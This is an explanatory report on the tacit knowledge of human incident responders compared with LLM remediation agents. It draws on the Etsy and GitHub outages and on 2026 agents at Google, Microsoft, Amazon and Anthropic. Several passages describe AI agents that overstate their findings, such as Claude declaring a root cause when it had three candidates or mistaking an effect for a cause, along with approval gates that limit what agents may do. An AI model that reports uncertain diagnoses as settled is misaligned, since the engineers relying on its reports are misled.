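# What Experienced Incident Responders Know That Autonomous Remediation Agents Miss

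## What are remediation agents, and what is tacit knowledge?

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a running software service that needs a response. Responders are the engineers, often on call, who diagnose and repair incidents. In 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and some smaller companies also give part of this work to remediation agents, which are systems built on large language models that investigate an incident with software tools and then propose or carry out a repair.

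Experienced responders rely on a lot of knowledge that no manual contains. Philosophers and sociologists call this knowledge tacit, meaning that it guides skilled action but people either haven't put it into words or can't fully do so. An agent's chances of acquiring the knowledge may depend heavily on which of these is true.

### One incident, from alert to postmortem

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on automated operations, describes a representative fault in a payment service. A team releases a new version of the service that keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills, and the program repeatedly stalls while it tries to free some. Payment calls slow down, and the checkout service, still waiting for an answer, sends its calls again. These repeated calls add load, which slows the payment service further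 until it misses its service-level objective, the company's target for its speed or availability.

At this point, engineers may not have noticed anything. The company monitors the service through telemetry, which is the metrics, logs and traces that a running system produces. Metrics are numbers tracked over time, such as the share of payments that take longer than a second. Logs record single events, and a trace follows one customer's request through every service it touches. When the delay crosses a threshold, the monitoring system sends an alert to the phone of whoever is on call.

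At Google, that person must typically start work within five minutes on a service that customers use directly, and within thirty minutes on less urgent systems, according to *Being an On-Call Engineer* (Spadaccini and Guliani, 2015). The five-minute limit is so short because a service that promises 99.99% availability can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter.

The engineer first triages the alert, which means judging whether the problem is real, how bad it is and who should handle it. A runbook, which is a written procedure for diagnosing or repairing a known kind of failure, may help here. If the problem spans several teams, or nobody can say how long it will last, the engineer escalates by bringing in more people, expertise or authority. The group may also switch to a formal protocol with set roles.

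Diagnosis is harder than the example above suggests, because the responder sees the effects before the cause. Retries and queues can make an affected component look worse than the one where the fault began, so the checkout service may well show the most alarming graphs. The responder has to work back from there to the payment service, and then to its latest release. That release is the root cause, the fault or change that an investigation names as the source of an incident. Many incidents have several root causes.

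Mitigation, an action that stops or reduces the harm, can happen before any of this. Restarting the payment service empties its memory and reduces the delay for a while, but the fault remains. Rolling back to the previous version removes the fault. Even then, the service has not recovered until it meets its objective again and the backlog of waiting requests has cleared. Afterwards somebody writes a postmortem, a review with a full timeline of events. Google requires one after significant incidents, and its postmortems look for causes without blaming individuals. Spadaccini and Guliani estimate that an average incident takes six hours of work, including the postmortem.

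The alert in this example measured delay, and a responder has to infer the business impact, which was abandoned orders. Business impact is the harm that an incident does to customers, revenue, data, legal duties and reputation.

### How an agent works through the same steps

Ordinary scripts have restarted failing servers for decades. A script runs the same action every time, whereas an agent chooses its next step in the light of what it has just found, so that, as Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* puts it, the same symptom might lead to a restart in one case and to extra capacity in another. Zhao and colleagues write the choice as a formula:

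dₜ ~ π(Bₜ, O₀:ₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P)

The decision d at step t can be a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a halt. It depends on the causes still under consideration (B), everything observed so far (O), a map of service dependencies (G), operational knowledge such as runbooks and past incidents (K), the available tools (T) and the agent's current permissions (P). π is the agent's method of choosing, which in practice is mostly the language model. After each step, the agent updates B and O with the new evidence and chooses again.

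*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how this works at Google, where site reliability engineers (SREs) look after the large services. Google's agent, AI Operator, receives an alert and starts several investigations in parallel. It reads logs, inspects the state of production and looks into dependent jobs through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and ordinary software executes. It forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them, guided by examples of how people investigated similar incidents. Then it selects a mitigation.

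AI Operator cannot carry out that mitigation directly. It sends the request to a separate control system, which does a dry run, confirms that the action concerns an open incident and checks for other actions already under way. If the risk looks too high, the control system sends the request to an engineer for approval. After the action, AI Operator waits for a set period and stops if the alert has cleared. Otherwise, it investigates again and tries something else. When it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its operating limits, it hands the incident to a person with a record of what it has examined.

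*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an incident chosen to show the system at its best. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product, where responses from one of the models were stalling halfway. An agent with read-only access to the systems posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with the evidence and a recommended next action. It had narrowed the cause to two possibilities, a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity. The engineer on call still made the final decision, reading the brief and settling the next step in one sentence.

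### How far companies let agents act in 2026

Google grades autonomy by what a person still has to do. Papapanagiotou and colleagues distinguish five levels.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitors, at most | Investigate, decide and carry out every change |
| L1, assisted | Investigates and suggests a cause | Approve any action and carry it out by hand |
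| L2, partial autonomy | Investigates, proposes a plan, carries it out after approval | Approve each plan |
| L3, high autonomy | Detects, decides and acts alone in specific, well-defined situations | Handle new situations and those that need several steps |
| L4, full autonomy | Plans a sequence of actions, watches the effects and changes course until the service is stable | Nothing during the incident |

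The step from L2 to L3 matters most for tacit knowledge because it removes the engineer's check on each plan. At L2, an engineer reads the plan before anything changes and brings to it whatever they know about the system.

AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor ones. The other companies do not use Google's scale, so placing their products on it takes some interpretation. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), made its DevOps Agent generally available in March. According to AWS's *What's new*, customers have been able to ask the agent to carry out actions since August, but actions that create or modify resources stay off until a customer enables them. AWS has renamed the product Ops Agent and promises on its current product page that "nothing runs until you approve", which places it at L2.

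Customers of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can choose between a Review mode, which corresponds to L2, and an Autonomous mode, which corresponds roughly to L3. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for production incidents, but incident response plans default to Autonomous. Even in Review mode, only infrastructure changes need approval, so the agent can send e-mails and chat messages without it.

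Microsoft also publishes the largest numbers. In March, Jain (2026), in *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent*, counted more than 35,000 incidents "mitigated" inside the company, while another Microsoft post describes the same number as "handled autonomously". By August, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 1.5 million incidents processed across over 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50%" resolved without a person. "Mitigated", "handled", "processed" and "resolved" may not mean the same thing. For example, an agent that closes a false alarm has handled an incident without mitigating anything. The "up to 50%" figure is also a maximum, and the average isn't given.

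Smaller companies say they go further. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released an on-call version in October. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it diagnosed and repaired all 17 faults in SREGym-Lite, a benchmark that reproduces failures in live test systems, and that it handled half of incidents from start to finish at one customer, AngelList. That could be L3 or close to L4, depending on what those incidents were. *Stories from the Factory Floor*, by the software company LaunchDarkly, describes how three agents there take an alert as far as a proposed code change without routine human intervention.

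Agents are also starting to take on coordination. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* observed that vendors were automating diagnosis and repair, but not the work of keeping responders informed and directing their efforts usefully. NeuBird then launched an agent in December that replaces the incident commander and calls on people for decisions that require human judgement. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) relies on an interview with a NeuBird executive and reports no results, so it shows little more than that such a product is now on sale.

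Published research is more cautious than the market. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems based on language models and classed 14 as copilots, which advise a person, and six as investigators, which have read-only access. The other two could change a running system within tight limits, but neither had been tested in a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. (Their scale also runs from L0 to L4, but the levels mean different things.) The best-controlled company result covers only assistance. In randomised comparisons at Google, showing responders a suggested cause cut the average time to mitigation by 10%. The mistakes agents make when they act alone are a separate matter, though *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026), a talk by a reliability engineer at Anthropic, already points to trouble telling causes from correlations.

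### What "tacit" covers

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the idea of tacit knowledge its best-known wording in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples is that people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but usually cannot say which features they went by.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades among physicists, thought the term "tacit knowledge" covered several things. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts them by what keeps people from explaining what they know. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, because they guard it, take it for granted, or don't realise that the other person lacks it. Collins had seen this in the 1970s among laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None of the laboratories in the study got one working from written sources alone; the successful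 ones had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body and brain. Physicists can write down how a cyclist must steer to stay upright, but no cyclist can apply the formula fast enough while wobbling. Collins allowed that a fast enough machine could. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Riding in traffic, for example, takes a feel for what other road users expect, which differs from city to city and changes over time. Collins held that people get this feel only by living among those who share it. In 2010, before language models had learned from much of what societies write down, he saw no prospect of machines doing so.

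Bodies matter little in front of a screen, so incident response needs a slightly different division, into unwritten knowledge, recognition skill and group knowledge.

Unwritten knowledge is what people could state but nobody has recorded, which is close to Collins's relational kind. Suppose an old billing system refuses connections for a few minutes whenever its certificate renews. Its longtime engineer can explain this in a sentence, but a newcomer who hasn't been told will lose half an hour to it. Rachleff and colleagues call such facts "tribal knowledge". *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues at Microsoft, describes diagnostic knowledge about cloud databases as scattered across documentation and the experience of senior engineers.

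Recognition skill lets a person see what a situation is, or that something is wrong, without being able to say fully how, as in Polanyi's example of recognizing a face in a crowd. When availability dips at Kiro, the cause might be a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad release or a badly tuned alarm, and the responder needs to check different logs for each. Somarouthu describes good triage as "knowing which five of five hundred questions to ask first". A responder who can do this may be unable to state the rule behind it. Recognition can also be wrong. Spadaccini and Guliani warn that when an alert fires for the fourth time in a week, and the first three had the same outside cause, a tired engineer may assume the fourth does too.

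Group knowledge is spread across a team and its habits, so no one person holds all of it. Surfing Complexity describes an overloaded database whose owners can see that the pattern of queries has changed but must ask the team whose software sends the queries to find out why. Each half of the answer is easy to state, but knowing whom to ask is partly a matter of habit. This sense of group knowledge is broader than Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which can't be broken down into pieces that individuals could state.

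The division matters because each kind of tacit knowledge needs a different remedy. In the formula for an agent's decisions, unwritten knowledge is missing from K, the store of runbooks and past cases, so the remedy is to write it down where the agent will find it. Recognition skill is part of π, the agent's way of choosing. A longer runbook may do little for this skill, and an agent would more plausibly acquire it from many examples of good investigations or from practice with feedback. For group knowledge, the agent has to reach the people or systems that hold the other pieces and determine when to do so. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* describes a hypothetical incident in which one team's agent queries another team's agent about a shared network gateway and receives the configuration change that caused the problem. This works if the missing piece is recorded somewhere, but a connection between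 agents will not find an understanding that exists only among a few people who have worked together for years.

One objection is that knowledge called "tacit" is often just poorly documented. Google has expected written guidance for every alert since at least 2015. The agent at Kiro draws on 107 playbooks, and when it encounters a new kind of incident, it drafts a new playbook or an addition to an existing one for engineers to review. One addition, to the playbook on rate limits, went in the same night, which suggests that the knowledge in it had been undocumented rather than tacit.

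Zhu and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that troubleshooting guides take a lot of labour to maintain, go out of date as systems change and miss many kinds of rare failure. These are practical problems, though, and more writing would help with them. A better answer is that experts may not know what to write. A veteran who sees at once that a graph looks wrong can produce a tidy runbook that omits the cue they noticed. If that is right, agents with complete documentation should still fail where veterans succeed, whereas if the objection is right, skilled questioning should bring out nearly everything the veterans know, and agents that read the answers should catch up with them.

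## How do experienced responders find the fault, and what do agents miss?

If experts can't fully explain what they know, researchers have to study what they do. *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015), a master's thesis at Lund University, does this for an outage at Etsy, an online marketplace. The outage caused only about an hour of degraded service, but the thesis follows the engineers' search for the cause almost minute by minute.

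### The Etsy outage of 4 December 2014

Allspaw used process tracing, a method of building a timed record of what each person saw, thought and did. He collected the engineers' chat transcripts, logs of the dashboards they opened, the times they changed code and the alerts that fired. He then interviewed engineers, using this record to prompt their memories. Eight of them took part in the response, five from infrastructure and three from product teams.

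A detailed summary of the thesis, also titled *Trade-offs under pressure*, describes the main events. At 1:06 p.m., during the holiday shopping season, people began to report trouble with the home page. Logged-in customers should have seen items chosen for them, but the site was showing everyone a generic list of trending items. The team that owned the page was in a conference room, where a lunchtime session about that feature had just begun.

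Engineers gathered in two chat channels and paused new releases. At 1:18, one of them noticed that a request used to fill the page's sidebar had become far slower. The group discussed turning the sidebar off so that the rest of the page could load. The team had built a switch for this situation, and once everyone agreed, a product engineer started on the change.

Meanwhile, the others kept looking for the cause. At 1:21, an infrastructure engineer pasted a line from a log into the chat. *Whispers in Chaos* (Reed, 2018) reproduces the line, which records a request for data about a particular shop and a reply with status code 400, meaning that the request was faulty. Twenty-four seconds later, the same engineer posted the possible meanings of that code, taken from Etsy's own software.

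At 1:24, the group considered whether a shop featured on the home page might be to blame. At 1:28, an engineer reported that errors from one part of Etsy's programming interface matched the pattern of the errors in the sidebar. By 1:32, the engineers had narrowed these errors down to requests for a single shop, which had closed. At 1:36, they learned why the home page was requesting a closed shop. The sidebar included a module that showed posts from Etsy's blog, and one post, by an employee, linked to the employee's own shop.

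At about 1:40, the engineers invited a member of the blog's infrastructure team into the chat and decided to take the post down. Between 2:00 and 2:15, they turned the sidebar back on without the blog module and allowed releases again.

One closed shop could slow down Etsy's whole home page because the site's cache did not store 400 errors. A cache stores the answer to a request so that the software doesn't have to work it out again. Without a stored error, the software repeated the full request for the closed shop each time somebody loaded the page. The engineers left the blog module off overnight while they changed the code to cache these errors.

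The summary counts five hypotheses during the outage. Allspaw's map of the diagnosis, which Reed also reproduces, labels about a dozen, probably because it separates variants of the same idea. Several concern the shop, and others concern changes to the network, the load balancer or the database, or a fault in the blog software.

From this record, Allspaw derived four rules of thumb:

1. Look first for a link between the problem and the latest changes to the software.
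2. If no change fits, widen the search to anything that might have contributed.
3. Follow the lead that comes to mind most easily, because the symptoms resemble either a past incident that was hard to diagnose or a recent one.
4. When changing code to contain the problem, rely on review by colleagues more than on automated tests.

Checking recent changes did not solve this outage, because the trigger was a blog post and a closed shop. The engineers solved it by widening the search. They twice pushed changes to the live site without waiting for the automated tests to finish. One engineer explained in Allspaw's follow-up survey that reverting to old code is fairly safe because that code has already run in production. The engineer would be more likely to wait for the tests with a new patch, which could break something else.

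### Which kinds of tacit knowledge the engineers used

Allspaw reports "heuristics and other tacit knowledge" together, so sorting the turning points into unwritten knowledge, recognition skill and group knowledge takes some inference. Knowing about the sidebar switch was at most unwritten knowledge, since anyone on the team could have told a newcomer about it in a sentence, and it may well have been documented.

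Picking out the log line with the 400 error looks more like recognition skill. The code's meaning could be found in Etsy's software, but somebody first had to see that this line deserved attention. Noticing at 1:28 that two sets of errors had the same pattern also looks like recognition, although a program that compares graphs could do this too.

The engineers drew on group knowledge to link the closed shop to the blog post. They had to combine facts about the home page, the shop and the blog, which different people looked after. Relying on a colleague's review over a test also depends on the group, because engineers have to know whose judgement to trust about which code.

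The slowdown happened because the cache did not store 400 errors. That fact is harder to classify. It can be written in one sentence, but nobody seems to have had it in mind at 1:06, and the engineers discovered it during the incident. Their experience helped them search well, but a runbook that recorded everything they knew that morning would probably not have contained the answer.

One outage at one company can't show how common these rules are, or whether they work better than others. Allspaw identified them in an incident that ended well, but following whatever comes to mind could easily mislead a team. A responder who has just dealt with a network fault may be too quick to suspect another one. Working this quickly also risks fixation, which is staying with an explanation after the evidence points against it.

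### Recognition narrows the search

Research on firefighters describes something similar to following the lead that comes to mind. The standard theory held that a decision-maker lists the options, scores each one and picks the best. To learn how people decide when they have only seconds, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire commanders for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988). The commanders had 23 years of experience on average, and each discussed a difficult incident they had led, most from the past year.

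After each commander told the whole story, the interviewers built a timeline and asked about every point at which the commander could have acted differently. They identified 156 such points and found signs that the commander had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of them. At over 80%, the commander had recognized the situation as a typical case and taken the typical action for it. Klein and colleagues called this recognition-primed decision.

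The interviewers first tried to get the opposite answer by asking questions designed to bring out deliberate comparison, and they tried other questions only when these failed. Still, the evidence is the commanders' memories of their own thinking, which the researchers regarded as an indirect measure. Commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing between options, so the researchers had to infer many of the alternatives. The percentages also describe only how the commanders decided, not how often they were right.

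Unlike firefighters, software responders usually have to find the cause before the best action is obvious. The Etsy engineers went through about a dozen ideas instead of recognizing the cause immediately. In software, recognition mostly helps people choose where to look.

In *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, Chan and Cooper (2020) describe how engineers narrow the search for a fault. In 2019, they analysed a year of Google's postmortems, chose 20 incidents that varied in scale, cause and number of people responding, and interviewed the first responders. They excluded security incidents and data correctness problems.

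Every engineer interviewed had started with metrics, checking many components quickly to see which were unhealthy. They typically turned to logs and traces only once they knew which component had failed. The Etsy engineers did much the same, spotting the slow sidebar request at 1:18 and the telling log line at 1:21. But the approach varied by job. Engineers who worked on a single product went to the logs sooner, looking for errors. Site reliability engineers, who are often on call for several services, looked for familiar patterns of failure that could occur in any of them.

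One of these patterns is the shape of a graph. A step, where errors jump and stay high, means something changed suddenly and remained changed. A spike means something changed and then stopped, and a slope suggests a new release is gradually spreading. In a case that Chan and Cooper present as exemplary, an engineer saw errors in a few locations and had a colleague route traffic away from those locations. Once customers were protected, she asked when the problem had begun, what shape the graph had and which recent changes fitted. She found that a new line of code was crashing the service and rolled back to the previous version. She had mitigated the incident in less than 20 minutes.

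The engineers in this study could put some of their recognition skill into words, and an agent could easily apply a rule about steps and slopes. But the study doesn't test whether a newcomer who knows these rules does as well as a veteran. The rules also give little guidance for cases where several changes happen at once, which some of the engineers said were extremely hard to untangle.

### Experts work with an inaccurate picture of the system

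A responder recognizes patterns by comparing what is on the screen with a mental model, an internal picture of the system's parts and how they interact. The best-known evidence on how good these models are comes from SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University. In March 2017, about 20 people met in New York, where each of the three companies' teams presented one of its own incidents and the other teams questioned them. Researchers from Ohio State, who had spent weeks on site with the companies over the previous year, drew out the common themes in a report called STELLA.

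Engineers can't see software running, so they infer what it is doing from text and graphs. The STELLA report describes the mental models they use as incomplete, "buggy" and quick to go out of date. It also states a rule, named after the researcher David Woods, that any one person's model of a system rapidly becomes less accurate as the system grows more complex.

In one of the three incidents, a server had become so slow that even a command to list files took minutes. Engineers examined the server, the machines around it and the network, and found nothing unusual. The cause was a program called Logstash, which received the server's log messages and had almost stopped accepting them. A tool on the server tried to write every command the engineers typed to the blocked log, and each command hung until that attempt timed out. The engineers did not consider a cause downstream of the server until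 late in the response.

All three incidents surprised the experts involved, mostly because they discovered dependencies they hadn't known about. The experts were good at using a flawed model as a starting point and revising it quickly. Early on, they had no hypotheses and looked broadly across the system for cues, which the report connects to Klein's work.

The companies chose the incidents, and their engineers had contained all three, so the workshop can't show how often a wrong model of the system makes things worse. Chan and Cooper describe a case where it did. One engineer at Google was investigating a drop in availability from 99.9% to 91%. Another, responsible for a service that the first engineer's depended on, saw that it was running short of quota and tried to add some. He misunderstood the tool and removed a server in one location instead. Errors rose elsewhere as traffic moved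 to servers already in trouble. He thought the change was safe, so he didn't watch it closely. The two connected their findings only after the first engineer searched the logs of several services and found new errors that began when the server disappeared.

These findings suggest that an agent might not match experts even if it had everything they know in writing. An agent with a complete record of what the engineers believed about the slow server would have started with the same gap in its understanding. It would also have needed their ability to notice that this understanding was wrong.

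### What agents now do well

Agents are already faster than people at much of the searching. In his March 2026 talk at QCon London, Palcuie divides incident response into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. He calls Claude, Anthropic's model, superhuman at observing. It can query many metrics sources at once, write the queries with almost no mistakes and read thousands of lines of logs without losing attention.

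His best example comes from New Year's Eve, when Anthropic's service for Claude Opus 4.5 began returning more internal errors than usual. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate through Claude Code, the company's coding agent. He had already written it a guide to how a request travels through Anthropic's servers. It also had a file describing where the company keeps its data.

Within seconds, Claude traced the errors to the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks without trouble, so Claude looked at the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. It then found that the requests came from about 200 accounts, which had all started sending them at roughly the same time that night. These accounts belonged to a batch of about 4,000 created in the same period with the same e-mail pattern, and the other 3,800 had never sent a request. Claude concluded that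 this was fraud and that the errors were a side effect.

Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors and reported a bug to another team, and would not have called in the people who deal with account abuse on New Year's Eve. The guide had given Claude unwritten knowledge about the system, but it had no instruction to move from the error to the accounts behind it. A similar widening of the search solved the Etsy outage.

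Fast reading also narrows the gap between new and experienced staff. In another incident, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and had not yet trained for on-call work asked Claude to read the logs of a crashing program. Claude found the file and line number of the failure before Palcuie had finished reading two pages.

Palcuie does not name the model that did the investigating; Opus 4.5 was the service that was failing. Another Anthropic account, *Claude on call*, does not give a model version either. It describes an agent that responds first when the systems that test and release the company's own code break down. About half the time, Claude's first analysis appears within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and at its quickest Claude has named the root cause within four. In one incident, about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude found that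 they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. A colleague switched it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the problem had gone.

This is Allspaw's first rule of thumb, carried out quickly and correctly. But the article promotes a product, and it mentions that Claude's first diagnosis is sometimes wrong without giving a figure for how often. Broken tests inside a company are probably also easier to diagnose than a failure that reaches millions of customers, and a wrong guess does less harm.

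A current agent could plausibly have done most of the Etsy diagnosis in a few minutes, because queries are enough to find the slow request, notice the 400 errors and count them by shop. To make the connection to the blog post, the agent would have needed a way to search the blog's content and something to prompt that search.

### Knowing what normal looks like

Agents have more trouble judging whether anything is wrong. Large systems vary from moment to moment, and the STELLA report describes how even experts struggle to tell an incident from ordinary variation. Reacting to everything wastes time on noise, but waiting may mean missing the chance to stop something serious.

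*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's agents "cannot distinguish good state from bad", so people or separate alerting systems have to start them. This mainly describes how companies build agents, and doesn't show that the underlying models lack the ability. In the New Year's Eve case, Claude could tell that 200 accounts sending exactly 22 images was abnormal. An agent can also compare today's traffic with last week's, as Palcuie recommends.

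Such comparisons show that something is unusual, but a responder also has to know whether it is acceptable. In another STELLA incident, an engineering team tried to set up a single test server, but their tools began installing an incompatible version of the web server Apache on several hundred machines. The site stayed up because the update process was broken on a few machines, so they kept the old version. Those machines were faulty by the company's own standards, but an agent that restored them to their official configuration would have brought down the last working servers.

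In the system that Li and colleagues built, a person describes in ordinary language what the application must be able to do, and the agent turns this description into automated health checks. Anthropic's on-call agent instead uses data from a new service, watching it for a few days and suggesting when alerts should fire. *Claude on call* gives the example of a rule that wakes an engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for five minutes, unless a known release is under way. The agent could derive the 2% threshold from past traffic, but to apply the exception it needs to know what people have planned. Agents can therefore learn a good deal about what is normal, provided somebody tells them what the system is for and what is going on around it.

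### Knowing the system's history

Palcuie found that Claude writes postmortems that read well and are about 80% right. It tends to pick a single root cause where engineers would see several, and it lacks the history that explains why the system is the way it is. For instance, a team may never have tested its backup database. That omission matters for the postmortem, but the reason for it may go back years and isn't in any log. Palcuie now tells Claude to leave a marker for a human wherever it is uncertain, and nobody treats the document as official until people have resolved every marker.

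This works only if the agent can tell that something is missing. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of coding agents, suggests that it often can't. One agent in the study broke two unwritten agreements between parts of a program. It never looked for information about them, and its reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed a gap. The code it could see contained no hint that there was more to find. Diagnosing software is a different task from writing it, and an incident at least produces symptoms, but an agent may still not know which question about the past to ask.

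History is the easiest of the three gaps to reduce, because much of it is knowledge that nobody has written down. Li and colleagues note that agents usually discard what they have learned when an incident ends, and compare each agent to "a freshly hired on-call engineer for a single incident". When their own system kept notes and reused them, it resolved recurring faults 52% faster across 11 test applications. Anthropic's on-call agent keeps a file of past incidents and reads it before each new investigation. After the engineer who built the agent assumed a cause from a configuration file before checking the metrics, Claude added an entry saying to look at the data first.

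Records of this kind start when the agent starts running, so they won't include the reasons for a decision an engineer made ten years earlier unless somebody adds them. They help least with a fault the system has never had before, which is when experienced responders are most valuable.

### Telling a cause from a coincidence

The failure that worries Palcuie most is a broken cache at Anthropic. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The servers store intermediate results in a KV cache so they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each token. If this cache breaks, the servers suddenly have to reprocess many prompts, which takes computing power that nobody had planned for.

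On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time he asked Claude about such a graph, it answered that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers. It had mistaken an effect of the fault for the cause. He says he corrected it "six, seven times". A note in Claude's standing instructions covers this fault, but he expects the same confusion in "the other 99 situations".

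Palcuie says a new colleague would make the same mistake, and that experienced engineers often blame a release because it came just before the trouble. He avoids the error because he has seen this outage many times and remembers to check the cache. He is following Allspaw's rule of looking for a resemblance to past incidents, which here keeps him from settling on the obvious explanation. Palcuie's account is one engineer's experience with a fault he knows well, and he doesn't say how often Claude or his colleagues get other faults wrong.

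If he is right that the note doesn't carry over to other faults, then Claude lacked a habit of asking what else could produce the same graph, as well as a fact about caches. That habit would be a recognition skill, and Claude would gain it only one fault at a time from a longer file of notes.

Research on agents has found related errors. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models alerts and information about how the system's parts depended on each other, then classified their mistakes. The 16 categories include blaming the component where a symptom appears, claiming a causal link that the evidence doesn't support, settling on one hypothesis too early and keeping a claim after later evidence has contradicted it. All six models are now well behind the best ones, so how often they made these errors is weak evidence about current agents. *Cloud-OpsBench*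 (2026) describes agents that find useful evidence but misread it or give it too little weight. Some also fail to adjust their search to what they have already established. The paper does not estimate how common these failures are. Devin's perfect score on a small benchmark shows that newer agents can trace some causes.

Experienced responders also start from coincidences, since looking at the latest change means looking for a correlation. The difference is that they then test their hypotheses. After the Etsy engineers shared each hypothesis, they looked for evidence that would confirm or refute it. By contrast, Palcuie has to stop Claude from announcing that it has found the root cause when it has found three possible ones. Describing the talk in the conference programme, Palcuie writes that the model sometimes feels like "an overconfident junior".

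Often the surest way to tell a cause from a coincidence is to change something and see what happens. Sruthi, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Demystifying the Fight Against Complexity* that engineers frequently intervene in live cloud systems to diagnose them. Palcuie recommends rolling back the suspect release, if that is easy, and checking whether the errors go down. An agent with read-only access, like the one at Kiro, can propose such an experiment, but an engineer has to decide whether it is worth the risk and then carry it out, as happened with the 44 missing tests.

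## How do responders weigh the harm to the business, and can agents?

Rolling back a release to test a hypothesis can hurt customers. To decide whether to try it, a responder needs some idea of how much harm the outage is doing and what the repair could destroy. Often no option protects everything, so engineers have to make what SNAFUcatchers call a sacrifice decision. They give up a feature, some data or some time to protect something worth more, as the Etsy engineers did when they turned off the sidebar.

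*Hard Problems We Handle in Incidents* (Allspaw, 2021) lists harsher examples. Engineers may split a network in two so that it can recover, kill slow database queries until somebody fixes the code behind them, or temporarily weaken the encryption between data centres so that delayed copies of the data can catch up. SNAFUcatchers describe a software vendor whose responders blocked traffic from one customer whose flood of requests was slowing the service for everyone else.

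Responders make something worse on purpose with each of these actions, so they have to know what it is worth to the business. This often depends on facts outside the software. Another of Allspaw's examples is a stock exchange that halted trading during the day to repair a fault. An executive gave two reasons that would not appear in a server's logs: the stocks could still trade elsewhere, and the exchange needed to be running again for the close.

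Sacrifices are also hard to judge afterwards. SNAFUcatchers point out that people readily criticise even the successful ones, because everyone can see what was lost and the disaster never happened. If a company stays closed for a morning because it isn't sure its system is in the right state, nobody can prove that opening would have been worse. An agent that learned only from recorded outcomes might conclude that the company was too cautious.

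### GitHub chose a day of degraded service over lost data

GitHub, which runs a website where programmers store code and work on it together, has explained such a decision in detail. On 21 October 2018, maintenance work cut the connection between its network hub on the US East Coast and its main data centre there. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), the connection came back after 43 seconds, but the service remained degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

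The cut was long enough to trigger Orchestrator, a program that selects which database servers accept new data. It selected servers on the West Coast, and GitHub's applications began writing there as soon as the connection returned. But the East Coast servers held several seconds of writes that had never reached the West. Each side now had data the other lacked, so the engineers could not safely switch back.

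Orchestrator had followed its configuration correctly and met its technical goal of finding healthy database servers. But this automatic repair left the site barely usable, because the applications on the East Coast couldn't cope with a cross-country round trip for most of their database calls. This happened years before anyone gave such work to language models.

By 23:13 UTC, 21 minutes after the cut, the engineers understood that the problem affected several groups of databases. The West Coast servers collected nearly 40 minutes of new writes while staff worked out what to do. Returning directly to the East Coast would have put those writes at risk. The engineers kept the writes and rebuilt the East Coast databases from backups, knowing that many people would not be able to use the site.

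At 23:19, they reduced service a second time by pausing webhooks (automatic messages that notify other software of events on GitHub) and builds of the websites that customers publish through GitHub Pages. Both jobs could have endangered data that customers had already sent. GitHub describes the strategy as putting data integrity ahead of "site usability and time to recovery".

An agent could follow that ranking because GitHub has written it down, calling the confidentiality and integrity of user data its highest priority. GitHub (2021) reports the same choice in a later outage, when engineers stopped sending traffic to crashing database copies until the copies had finished an update.

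But the ranking doesn't determine how much availability to give up to protect a given amount of data. One of the busiest database groups had 954 writes stranded on the East Coast. The engineers saved the logs of such writes, ran the site without the missing data, and left other teams to reconcile it later, in some cases by contacting users. Even the highest priority could wait when little data was affected and the logs were safe.

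The engineers also underestimated how long recovery would take with the approach they had chosen. At 06:51, they told customers to expect recovery in two hours. They had assumed the database copies would catch up at a steady rate, but progress slowed, and the load grew as people in Europe and the United States started work. The copies were in sync at 16:24, more than nine hours after they gave that estimate.

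Pausing GitHub Pages also delayed the company's public explanation, because it used Pages for its own publishing. When webhooks resumed, more than five million events were waiting. The system dropped about 200,000 of them because they had passed their expiry time, and the engineers had to stop and extend it.

GitHub still believed that the longer outage was worth it, though nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The case shows that experienced staff can be clear about their priorities and still badly misjudge how long the resulting outage will last. GitHub also admitted that passing on the history of its trade-offs to newer employees was getting harder as it grew.

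### What responders take into account

Accounts as open as GitHub's seem to be rare. For *Hard Choices, Tight Timelines*, Maguire and Nash (2024) searched the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public incident reports from nearly 600 organisations. They found two results each for "tradeoff" and "sacrifice", compared with 101 for "disable" and 70 for "revert". They concluded that companies discuss these decisions internally but tend not to do so in public.

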